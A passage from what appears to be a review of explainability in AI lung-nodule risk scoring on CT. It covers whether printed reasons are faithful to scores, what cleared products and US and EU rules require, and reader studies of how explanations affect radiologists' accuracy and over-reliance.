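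No one appears to have published an experiment that tests how editing a nodule on CT affects both the model's score and its stated reason. Such an experiment would compare a spiculated and a smooth version of the same scan. If the smooth version gets a lower score and the model stops writing "spiculated", the original reason has good support. If the model drops the word but the score stays the same, the word described the scan but didn't account for the score. If the model still calls the smooth nodule "spiculated", the word didn't come from the nodule's edge, whatever happens to the score.

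### What each sentence would need

The table applies the three routes to the woman's 13 mm spiculated nodule. The template appears three times because its meaning depends on the numbers filled in. The sentences are illustrative and use PanCan figures where a score is needed.

| Route | Sentence in the report | Kind of claim | Check that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with descriptor ratings | "13 mm part-solid nodule with marked spiculation." | Description | Compare the ratings with those of several radiologists who haven't seen the output |
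| Template with attributions | "Spiculation added 0.77 to the log-odds, compared with the same nodule without spikes." | Contribution | Recalculate the contribution from the model, and confirm on the scan that the spiculation input is right |
| Template with a recalculated score | "Without spiculation, the risk would be 43% instead of 62%." | Effect of a change | Set spiculation to 0 and rerun the equation; for a model that reads the image, smooth the nodule in the scan and rerun the model |
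| Vision-language model beside a separate scorer | "The nodule has a spiculated margin." | Description | Ask yes-or-no questions about features that are present and absent; a link to the score would need a separate test of the scorer |
| One language model for both | "The risk is high because the margin is spiculated." | Unclear: contribution or effect of a change | Rerun the model on a smooth version and on a blank scan, and see whether both the score and the reason change |

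## What marketed systems disclose and what regulators require

Commercial nodule software tends to show a score without explaining it. In the United States, a company that wants to sell software for reading CT scans generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes a summary of each product it clears. The summaries of three nodule-scoring products describe what appears on the radiologist's screen, but none mentions a statement of how much shape or texture contributed to the score, such as "spiculation added 0.77 to the log-odds".

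### Three products and their outputs

Optellum's Lung Cancer Prediction is the oldest of the three, cleared in March 2021. The consultancy Innolitics hosts a copy of the summary, titled *Optellum Virtual Nodule Clinic, Optellum software, Optellum platform*. The user selects a nodule, and a convolutional network turns a three-dimensional crop of the scan into a whole number from 1 (very likely benign) to 10 (very likely malignant). A chart beside the number shows how often nodules with each score turned out to be cancer.

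The cancer risk that a score indicates depends on how common cancer is among the nodules being scored. Optellum's chart assumes that 30% are malignant. In the example screen that Innolitics describes, 93% of nodules with a score of 10 are cancers, which at that 30% rate means that a cancer is about 31 times as likely as a benign nodule to score 10. In the three European screening trials, where 2.3% of nodules were malignant, a score with the same 31-to-1 ratio would correspond to a risk of about 42%. Optellum's clearance covers nodules that doctors find by chance and excludes those found in screening.

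RevealDx's RevealAI-Lung has the same restriction. The FDA's clearance summary (2026) describes its output as a "malignancy similarity index" between 0 and 1, with a histogram of how many benign and malignant NLST nodules had each score. The histogram shows only counts, not the similar past cases that the name might suggest. It also comes from the training data. Models usually separate their training cases better than new ones, so a high score may look more decisive than it is, unless RevealDx plotted scores for cases it had held back. Optellum set its scale of 1 to 10 on nodules it had not used for training.

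Median Technologies' eyonis LCS, which the FDA cleared in February 2026, is the only one of the three with a US clearance for screening. It both finds and scores nodules. According to Innolitics' copy of the summary, the system's report gives measurements and pictures of each nodule along with the score.

| Product | Score | Shown with the score | US clearance covers screening |
|---|---|---|---|
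| Optellum Lung Cancer Prediction | 1 to 10 | Chart of cancer rates by score | No |
| RevealAI-Lung | 0 to 1 | Histogram of benign and malignant NLST nodules | No |
| eyonis LCS | 1 to 10 | Cancer rate in a reference population, slice number, two snapshots, diameters, volume | Yes |

None of the clearance summaries lists a heat map, a spiculation rating or a texture rating among the outputs. None of the products shows how much morphology counted, so the summaries report no test of whether such an explanation is accurate. A clearance summary isn't the full user manual, and other companies' products may show more.

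The official descriptions mention morphology in a way that could mislead. The US device database entry, the National Library of Medicine's *DEVICE*, describes Optellum's software as synthesising a nodule's "morphological characteristics into a single value". The RevealAI-Lung summary uses nearly the same wording for a program that extracts thousands of features, some after converting the image into frequencies. Neither summary describes a step that rates spikes or texture. RevealAI-Lung also uses a view of the whole CT slice, so its score could reflect emphysema away from the nodule.

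The strongest evidence on morphology in these summaries is indirect. RevealDx tested radiologists on benign and malignant nodules of almost equal average size (9.1 and 9.2 mm), and their AUROC rose from 0.54 without the software to 0.72 with it. Like the size-matched test by Antonissen and colleagues, this result shows that the score contains information beyond diameter, but doesn't identify that information. For eyonis LCS, Median added more spiculated nodules to the test set, but its summary gives no separate result for them.

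Long and colleagues combined Qure.ai's qCT with the PanCan equation. The combination comes closer to a system that could explain its scores, because anyone with the inputs could calculate how much spiculation contributed to the risk score. But the researchers tested the risk scores, not a printed statement about spiculation.

### How explanatory features dropped out

All three products reached the US market by the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. Optellum chose QuantX, a program for breast MRI, as its predicate. QuantX showed the user measurements of the lesion and past cases with similar scores, but Optellum's software shows neither.

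Optellum had to explain these differences, and in the summary it argues that similar cases would only add information and that the score already contains what the user needs. The company says it confirmed this with a reader study. The FDA cleared the product. RevealDx then named Optellum's software as its own predicate, so RevealDx was comparing its product with one that had already dropped both features.

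The reader study supports only part of Optellum's argument. Twelve doctors read 300 cases with and without the score and did better with it. This shows that the score helps, but not that also showing doctors similar cases or measurements would add nothing. To test that, the company would have needed a third set of readings with both the score and the extra information.

### What the FDA asks for

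Optellum's software and RevealAI-Lung fall under a rule for software that characterises lesions (21 CFR 892.2060). Because eyonis LCS also detects lesions, it falls under a second rule (21 CFR 892.2090). Both rules distinguish between what a company must show the FDA and what it must tell the user.

The company must give the FDA more technical information, including a detailed description of the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limitations. It must also provide its test plans and data, report how the software performs alone, and show that readers do better with it.

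Users receive the labelling, which includes the instructions for use. It must describe the intended patients, how to read a scan with the software, the software's inputs and outputs, compatible scanners, and situations in which the software may fail. It must also summarise the performance tests and break down the results by factors such as lesion characteristics. For software that both detects and characterises lesions, the instructions must explain how to interpret the output. Neither rule requires the labelling to describe the algorithm's internal components.

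These disclosures describe how a system works and performs in general. A radiologist can learn from them that eyonis LCS isn't meant for pure ground-glass nodules, but not why it gave a particular nodule a score of 8. Neither rule requires an explanation of individual scores.

Neither rule specifically requires a company that chooses to print a reason to test it. The labelling would presumably have to describe the reason as an output, but the required tests concern diagnostic accuracy, so software with helpful scores and false reasons could pass them. The clearance letters include a reminder that labelling must be truthful and not misleading. That requirement might cover a false claim in a manual that spiculation drives the score, but it is less clear whether it covers a sentence the software generates for one patient.

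The requirements also depend on a product's regulatory category. Innolitics' *Synapse Lung Nodule AI* records that the FDA cleared this Fujifilm product in May 2026 as image management and processing software. The special controls for that category list technical standards for images and do not mention a reader study. A program that rated spiculation without scoring malignancy might face lighter requirements if the FDA agreed that it belonged in this category.

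### The exemption for advice a doctor can check

US law does contain a test that concerns reasons. A law of December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on that exemption, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the version of 29 January. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

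1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The National Law Review interprets the fourth criterion as a transparency requirement, under which the software should explain its methods, data, validation and limitations in plain language and give clinicians enough context about the patient to review the recommendation.

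Software that scores nodules on CT scans counts as a device even if it explains its scores perfectly, with a contribution for every descriptor and a test of each one. To qualify as non-device software, it would have to meet all four criteria, and anything that analyses a CT scan fails the first. The guidance gives determining the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule as an example of a function that fails.

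If a radiologist types "13 mm, part-solid, spiculated, upper lobe" into a PanCan calculator and it returns 62%, the calculator could plausibly qualify as non-device software, because it works from medical information and the user can check every term in the equation. If software measures the same nodule on the scan and feeds the same values into the equation, the product is a device. The guidance makes the same distinction for written reports. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that drafts a summary and a guideline-based recommendation from a radiologist's findings, provided the radiologist reviews and finalises it. Software that also extracts the findings from the image remains under FDA oversight.

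The fourth criterion requires exempt software to show doctors the basis for its output, so their own check partly substitutes for the FDA review that this software doesn't need before sale. Cleared image software doesn't have to show its basis, but the FDA reviews its performance tests before it goes on sale.

### The European rules

In the European Union, nodule software is covered by medical device law and will also come under the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), these include products that are covered by certain existing safety laws and need an independent assessment before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that Article 6(1) still covers AI medical devices after this year's amendments. According to AuntMinnie's *Median gets CE marking for lung cancer screening software*, eyonis LCS is on the European market as a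 Class IIb device, a class that requires such an assessment.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, in its 2024 text, requires providers (here, software companies) to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers (hospitals) to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, they must also describe how the system can help explain its output and include information that helps the hospital interpret it.

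Because of the words "where applicable", the instructions have to cover contributions or heat maps only if the software produces them. If it produces only a score, Article 13 doesn't clearly oblige the company to add a reason for each patient. A well-documented chart of cancer rates might be enough to "interpret" the score, although a strict regulator could disagree. Technical standards may eventually settle this, but they have been delayed, and the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the delay as one reason for amending the Act.

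Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but in the 2024 text it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. That list includes software for emergency patient triage but not software that scores lung nodules, which is high-risk under Article 6(1). A screening participant therefore has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a nodule score. Even where the right applies, the deployer has to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could probably do that by saying that a score of 8 led it to bring the next scan forward, without mentioning the nodule's spikes or texture.

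None of the high-risk duties applies to nodule software yet. The omnibus amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's summary gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product safety laws, including medical devices. The 2024 Act also exempted high-risk systems already on the market unless their design later changed significantly. If the same exception applies from the new date, a product on sale before August 2028 could remain exempt from Article 13 for years.

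The duty may also become narrower before it takes effect. The omnibus preamble says the European Commission should be able to limit particular AI Act requirements for a product if another safety law already provides equivalent protection. Companies could argue that medical device law, which has its own rules on instructions for use, already covers what Article 13 requires.

### Requiring reasons or relying on validation

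In *Explainability for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) argue that leaving explanations out of clinical decision support threatens core ethical values in medicine. Their argument is partly practical. When a doctor and a system disagree, an explanation can help the doctor work out which is wrong. Suppose the software gives a small, smooth nodule 9 out of 10. Without an explanation, the radiologist has to guess whether the score reflects something she missed. If a faithful explanation pointed to an ECG electrode on the patient's chest, she could ignore the score.

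In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that existing explanation methods are unlikely to give trustworthy reasons for decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough validation on the developer's own data and on data from elsewhere, and caution against making explanations a condition for clinical use.

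Ali and colleagues' test of Grad-CAM and Tushar and colleagues' work on predicted descriptors mostly support these doubts about the methods. If the law required a reason for every score today, companies could comply most easily by giving reasons that merely sound plausible.

Validation can also fail to reveal problems such as Sybil's response to ECG electrodes. An object that appears in few scans hardly changes an AUROC, so a company could run a large, careful study without noticing the problem. Regulators could ask companies to test their software on edited scans before selling it, whether or not the software gives reasons for its output.

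It seems better to let companies omit reasons than to require them or ignore them altogether. But a company that gives a reason should have to show that changing the named feature changes the score. For the PanCan equation, that takes a line of arithmetic and a check that the inputs match the scan. For a network that reads the image, it would take an experiment, not yet done, on pairs of scans that differ only in the nodule's spikes. Until someone runs it, most companies would probably keep selling scores without reasons, and a radiologist assessing a smooth nodule would still have to guess why it got its score.

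## How explanations affect radiologists' judgements

Even a faithful explanation may not change a radiologist's decisions, or may make them worse. Researchers test this by showing clinicians an AI system's output with and without an explanation. Some ask whether the clinicians liked the explanation or trusted the system, and others count correct diagnoses. Only a few check whether clinicians rejected the AI's advice when it was wrong.

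A good result on one of these outcomes doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A radiologist could find the words "spiculated margin" helpful, trust the software more because of them, and then follow it when it wrongly labels a benign nodule as cancer. Researchers use the term over-reliance for following an AI system's advice when it is wrong.

Counting how often radiologists agree with wrong advice overstates over-reliance, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. If 40 of 100 radiologists agree with a false alarm, but 30 would have raised it without AI, the advice misled about 10 of them. One solution is to have radiologists record an answer before they see the AI's, then count the switches from right to wrong. But they may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given, so this method can underestimate how much the AI would influence them if its output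 were on the screen from the start.

### Listed features that the AI didn't produce

In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) asked 20 radiologists from seven Dutch hospitals to assess lung nodules on seven CT scans of the heart. The radiologists read each scan without AI, then saw the AI's recommendations and could revise their assessment. All 20 saw which nodules the AI had detected, whether it classed each one as benign or malignant, and how confident it was. Ten also saw each nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location, listed as an explanation.

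Two expert radiologists, not the AI, had written this list, but the participants didn't know that. The list could therefore describe the nodules accurately, but there was no evidence that the network had used any of the features on it.

Trust fell over the seven scans in the group that saw the list (P = 0.02), although Ewals and colleagues had expected the list to increase it. Trust didn't change significantly in the other group, and the two groups' changes differed significantly (P = 0.03). They measured trust with 12 statements such as "This model is trustworthy".

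The participants' comments suggest why they lost some trust. Some had noticed that nodules with similar size and morphology in the list got different malignancy predictions. A concept bottleneck would have given nodules with the same listed features the same prediction. The radiologists had in effect run a crude test of the explanation's faithfulness, which it failed, so their response was reasonable.

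They could do this only by comparing nodules. For any single nodule, the list looked plausible, and they couldn't have known from the screen that the network hadn't produced it. Comparing nodules is also an unreliable test. If a model responds to spiculation, size and emphysema, but its explanation correctly states the contributions of only the first two, similar-looking nodules would still get different scores. Radiologists might then distrust a faithful explanation because it was incomplete. A language model that wrote "spiculated" beside every high score would pass the test, because its reasons would always match its scores.

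The fall in trust is fairly weak evidence on its own. Each group had only ten radiologists. The researchers also made more than 20 comparisons of trust and of how well participants understood the system, each with a significance threshold of 0.05, so one or two significant results could easily occur by chance.

The list made no significant difference to what the radiologists decided. Across both groups, they changed the number of nodules in 27 of 140 assessments, the probability of cancer in 32 and the follow-up advice in 12. But the researchers designed the study to detect a large effect, such as changes in 30% of assessments compared with 10%, so they could have missed a smaller one.

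The AI's recommendations as a whole slightly improved radiologists' follow-up advice. Of the 12 changes in advice, seven corrected a mistake and one introduced a mistake, which raised the number of correct recommendations from 94 to 100. However, all seven scans in the study came from patients with lung cancer, so an AI that made radiologists more cautious would look helpful. The study couldn't show how many healthy people would have had unnecessary tests.

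### Explanations for wrong predictions

Gallée et al. deliberately included wrong predictions in their 2024 reader study. Six radiologists at University Hospital Ulm rated the malignancy of 36 LIDC-IDRI nodules with help from Proto-Caps, a model that rates a nodule's descriptors and shows similar training nodules as prototypes. For 12 nodules, the radiologists saw only the model's malignancy rating. For another 12, they also saw its descriptor ratings. For the remaining 12, they saw the malignancy rating, the descriptor ratings and the prototypes. In each set, the model was wrong about half of the nodules.

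The radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation when the model was right, but least accurate with it when the model was wrong. Descriptor ratings alone made little difference when the model was wrong. The radiologists' confidence in the model was about the same for all correct predictions, but for wrong predictions it tended to increase with the amount of explanation.

Yet the radiologists mostly liked the explanations. Five of the six said the descriptor ratings helped them judge malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes. Some valued both as reminders of what to look for. A developer who relied only on these opinions would probably have added the prototypes, even though results were worst with them when the model was wrong.

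The study is too small to settle the matter. For each type of output, six radiologists judged six wrong predictions, which gives only 36 answers. Each type also had its own set of 12 nodules, so the wrong predictions with prototypes may have involved harder nodules. The radiologists gave no rating before they saw the model's, so it is impossible to tell how many of their errors they would have made without seeing it.

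An answer counted as correct if it was within one point of the average LIDC-IDRI malignancy rating, which isn't a diagnosis. Some of the supposedly misled radiologists may therefore have been right about the disease.

The participants saw a single slice at a fixed contrast setting, without the patient's history. Gallée et al. suspect that this made them less sure of themselves and easier to persuade. Radiologists who could scroll through the whole scan might have found more of the errors.

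### The same images read twice

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. Three radiologists judged 912 CT images, first without and then with Grad-CAM heat maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, which would reduce errors from about 30 to about one for a radiologist who read all 912 images. Their reading time fell by about 25%.

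The order of the readings is a serious weakness. The radiologists had already seen every image when the heat maps appeared, so they could have remembered some of the images, and people usually work faster the second time. Showing half of the images with maps first and leaving several weeks between readings would have reduced this problem.

Recognising patients could also have helped the radiologists answer correctly. The model's test set contained 912 images, 38 from each of 24 patients, and every image from a patient with cancer had the label "cancer". If the radiologists read these images, they saw each chest repeatedly, and one who worked out a patient's diagnosis could then have answered correctly for dozens of images.

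Even if the heat maps caused the whole improvement, they may have helped by revealing the model's answer rather than by explaining it. A bright spot suggests that the model found something suspicious, and Nady and colleagues report test accuracies above 99% for their best models. Radiologists who copied such a model would have improved on 96.7% whether or not the map showed what the model relied on. To find out what the map added, the researchers would have needed readings in which radiologists saw the model's answer but no map.

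### Step-by-step explanations from a language model

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment outside lung screening that included this kind of comparison. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short patient description and at least one CT or MRI image, and asked for a written diagnosis. One randomly chosen group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step explanation that led to one diagnosis.

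The radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw a single diagnosis, and this comparison is the fairer measure of what the explanation added. Neither the single diagnosis nor the list significantly improved accuracy compared with working without AI.

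Part of the 7.2 points probably came from better advice. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when asked to explain itself step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, a difference that could account for up to about 5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three forms or wrong in all three, the step-by-step format had no significant effect, but they point out that this excludes the cases where AI support mattered most. In a separate analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better.

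The next table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list, it counts only GPT-4's first choice.

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

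Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong advice far less often with a step-by-step explanation than with the list, but about as often (30.4%) as with a single diagnosis (25.0% or 30.6%). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step explanations helped radiologists to recognise GPT-4's errors, which may be true in comparison with the list. The explanation seems to have made radiologists more willing to accept correct advice without making them better at rejecting wrong advice.

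The radiologists also didn't seem to mind errors in the explanation. In the step-by-step group, they accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong. In the other two formats, agreement was 9 and 13 percentage points lower when the explanation had errors, but the cases with and without errors were different, and GPT-4 may have made more mistakes explaining the harder ones. If the same holds for nodules, an explanation that wrongly calls a nodule "spiculated" might do little to stop radiologists from accepting the score.

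These figures concern whether an explanation was medically correct, and the experiment didn't test whether it was faithful. The three groups found the AI about equally helpful even though their accuracy differed, which is another example of opinions not matching results.

### Two experiments with X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) reports an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy, the average of a reader's accuracy on abnormal images and on normal images, was 83.8% for those who saw explanations with the AI's output and 79.1% for those who saw the output alone (95% confidence interval for the difference, 1.1 to 8.3 percentage points).

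Both groups had a disease detection rate of 90.4%. If that is the share of abnormal images they recognised, all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, with the share of normal images classified correctly rising from about 68% to 77%. This would be valuable in screening. But a lesion can be hard to find on a flat X-ray, and an explanation that helps a radiologist decide whether a lesion is there might not help her decide whether a visible nodule is cancer.

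*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians read X-rays with or without annotations as explanations. The annotations made the non-radiologists more accurate (P = 0.042) but had no significant effect on the radiologists' accuracy (P = 0.12). This is weak evidence of a difference between the groups, because one result just passed the usual threshold for significance and the other missed it. Annotations had no meaningful effect on either group's confidence in their diagnoses.

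### Trust depends on agreement

Clinicians seem to trust an explanation more when it matches what they already think. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, showed bone X-rays to 12 British radiographers with extra training in writing diagnoses. The radiographers first marked any abnormality themselves, then saw a Grad-CAM map and finally the AI's diagnosis. The more closely the map agreed with their own markings, the more they trusted the AI (correlation 0.52 to 0.58). Agreement with the AI's diagnosis correlated less strongly with trust (0.31 to 0.37).

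The radiographers agreed with the AI's diagnosis in 26 of 30 examinations, but when they considered an examination abnormal, they rejected the heat map 45.8% of the time. Hardly any said the AI would have changed their minds.

The 2024 study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found a much weaker relationship with explanations in words. It compared the features that clinicians selected for a skin lesion with those the AI named. When clinician and AI agreed on the diagnosis, more overlap between their reasons was associated with slightly more trust, but the correlation was only 0.087, so overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust.

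In both studies, trust increased with the plausibility of an explanation. Neither result is evidence that clinicians can recognise a faithful explanation.

Radiologists may trust an explanation format that is poor at exposing mistakes. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) compared explanations from a system that judges how far a cancer has spread. In interviews, radiologists expressed the most trust in the format closest to clinical reasoning, although it took more mental effort. A simpler format let them check individual lesions and find local errors, but gave too little information to judge the overall staging.

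### What the reviews' totals leave out

Reviews that count positive and negative studies make explanations look successful. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The table shows the results for each outcome from the studies that measured it explicitly.

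| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The row for decisions doesn't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of AI. One of its positive examples is an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI and heat maps. According to the same review, the AI's prediction alone raised accuracy to 87.7%. The heat maps added 0.8 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of the maps got worse.

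Counting studies also gives each one the same weight. The median number of evaluators was ten, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. The largest study had 118 participants, none with medical expertise. Only four of the 51 studies used CT.

Favourable opinions may not show that clinicians understood the explanation. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, which the review rates as having a low risk of bias, participants often overestimated how well they had understood the AI's output. Rosenbacke and colleagues, in an earlier count, were more cautious about trust. They found that explanations increased it in five of ten studies, had no effect in three, and could raise or lower it in the other two. They stress that more trust isn't necessarily an improvement, because the AI can be wrong.

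Over-reliance falls under safety in the table, where only two of six studies had positive results. Both tested displays meant to make doctors reconsider, such as one showing evidence for and against a diagnosis. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues ran a bigger test of ordinary explanations, collecting 2,760 decisions about mammograms from 92 radiologists. The review describes this study but doesn't count it because people had designed the explanations by hand. Heat maps didn't make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions, with or without numerical ratings of the lesion's features.

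One reason may be that doctors don't examine explanations more closely when the AI's advice is unsafe. The review cites an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues that found this in physicians. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews in which some physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations altogether because they seemed redundant, too complex or too slow to read, while others used them only to confirm what they already believed.

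### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement could come from how often the AI was right. Let q be the share of cases with right advice, r the readers' accuracy on those cases, and s their accuracy on the cases with wrong advice. Their overall accuracy is

A = q × r + (1 − q) × s

Suppose an explanation makes advice more persuasive whether it is right or wrong. As an invented example, let it raise r from 85% to 95% and lower s from 40% to 20%. The effect on overall accuracy then depends entirely on q:

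| Share of right advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 57.5% | −5.0 points |
| 80% | 76.0% | 80.0% | +4.0 points |
| 93% | 81.9% | 89.8% | +7.9 points |

The same explanation does harm when the AI's advice is right in less than two-thirds of cases, and good when it is right in more. Gallée et al. set this share at 50%, although Proto-Caps had a reported accuracy of 93%. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4's step-by-step advice to radiologists was right in 80% of cases. The two experiments could therefore get opposite results even if explanations affected both groups of radiologists in the same way. Overall accuracy can't show whether this happened, so researchers need to report results separately for right and wrong advice.

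For nodules, q can be low for the ones where explanations matter most. Software would probably give reasons mainly for nodules it considers suspicious, and most of those are benign. In the Dutch study, a "malignant" label meant a 25% to 38% chance of cancer. A 38% risk is a good reason for an earlier scan, so following the label wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. But an explanation that persuaded radiologists to treat these nodules as cancers would mislead them more often than it helped.

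The Dutch and Ulm results also appear to conflict because the researchers measured different things. In the Dutch study, explanations reduced radiologists' trust in the system, while in Ulm they tended to increase confidence in wrong predictions. The Dutch radiologists rated the system as a whole after seeing many nodules, so they had a chance to notice inconsistencies. The radiologists in Ulm rated their confidence in one prediction at a time. The same software could produce both results if a radiologist accepted one explanation after another but gradually came to doubt the system.

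The type of explanation probably matters too, but the evidence is limited. Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations based on examples or clinical concepts more promising than heat maps. Radiologists rated heat maps poorly in one study of prostate MRI and found no more lesions with them in another. In a third, explanations based on clinical concepts had positive results. The three studies differed in design and had only seven to ten readers each.

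The results from Ulm don't fit this ranking well, because prototypes are examples and descriptors are clinical concepts. The mismatch may have arisen because the prototypes only illustrated the model's own ratings. In the two studies with positive safety results, clinicians saw similar past cases to compare with the current one, or arguments on both sides. A nodule scorer could similarly show spiculated cancers alongside spiculated nodules that turned out to be benign.

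In a breast cancer experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians understood the AI less well and made less accurate diagnoses as its explanations became more detailed. Their trust in the AI didn't change. The same review rates the experiment as having a low risk of bias.

The effect of explanations depends less on case difficulty than one might expect, given that readers are unsure about difficult cases and need help with them. When Spitzer and colleagues divided their 20 cases into an easier and a harder half, the step-by-step group tended to do best in both. The readers' expertise may matter more, although the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues is only weak evidence for that.

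Finally, radiologists in an experiment know that they are evaluating AI and have time to study its output. The review found only four studies in real or nearly real clinical care. In one, Carlile and colleagues gave 45 emergency physicians AI results with Grad-CAM maps for suspected COVID-19 pneumonia, and the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. In another, on narrowed neck arteries, diagnoses improved at three centres. With so few studies, it is hard to tell whether the type of explanation, the disease or the setting caused the different results.

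### What radiologists ask for

Radiologists say they want both explanations and evidence that the system works. When Gallée et al. asked their six participants what makes an AI model trustworthy, five mentioned performance, including tests on scans from other hospitals and scanner manufacturers, and four mentioned an explanation of the model's judgement. The Dutch radiologists wanted to know more about the data behind the system and how its developers had established which nodules were malignant.

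An explanation of shape and texture alone would leave out much of what radiologists consider. Four of the six radiologists in Ulm wanted the model to include information it lacked, such as the nodule's size, its changes over time, or the patient's smoking history and earlier tumours. They specifically wanted it to include the nodule's position in the lung. Three of the six thought explanations would benefit beginners, but participants also worried that inexperienced radiologists might rely on them too much.

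Clinicians may value explanations most when they disagree with the AI. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review from December 2025, cites two studies in which explanations became more important during disagreement. A list of features is of limited use in such cases. If a radiologist judges a nodule harmless and the software classifies it as malignant, she can't tell from "13 mm, solid, smooth margin" which of these features raised the score, or by how much. Ewals and colleagues suggest that software should show how much each nodule feature contributed to the prediction, which their own list did not.

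The participants in Ulm also wanted to know how certain each prediction was. The Dutch radiologists already had this as a percentage and a small bar chart, and found the percentages hard to interpret. The chart showed "high confidence" for a malignant nodule when the chance of cancer was 38%.
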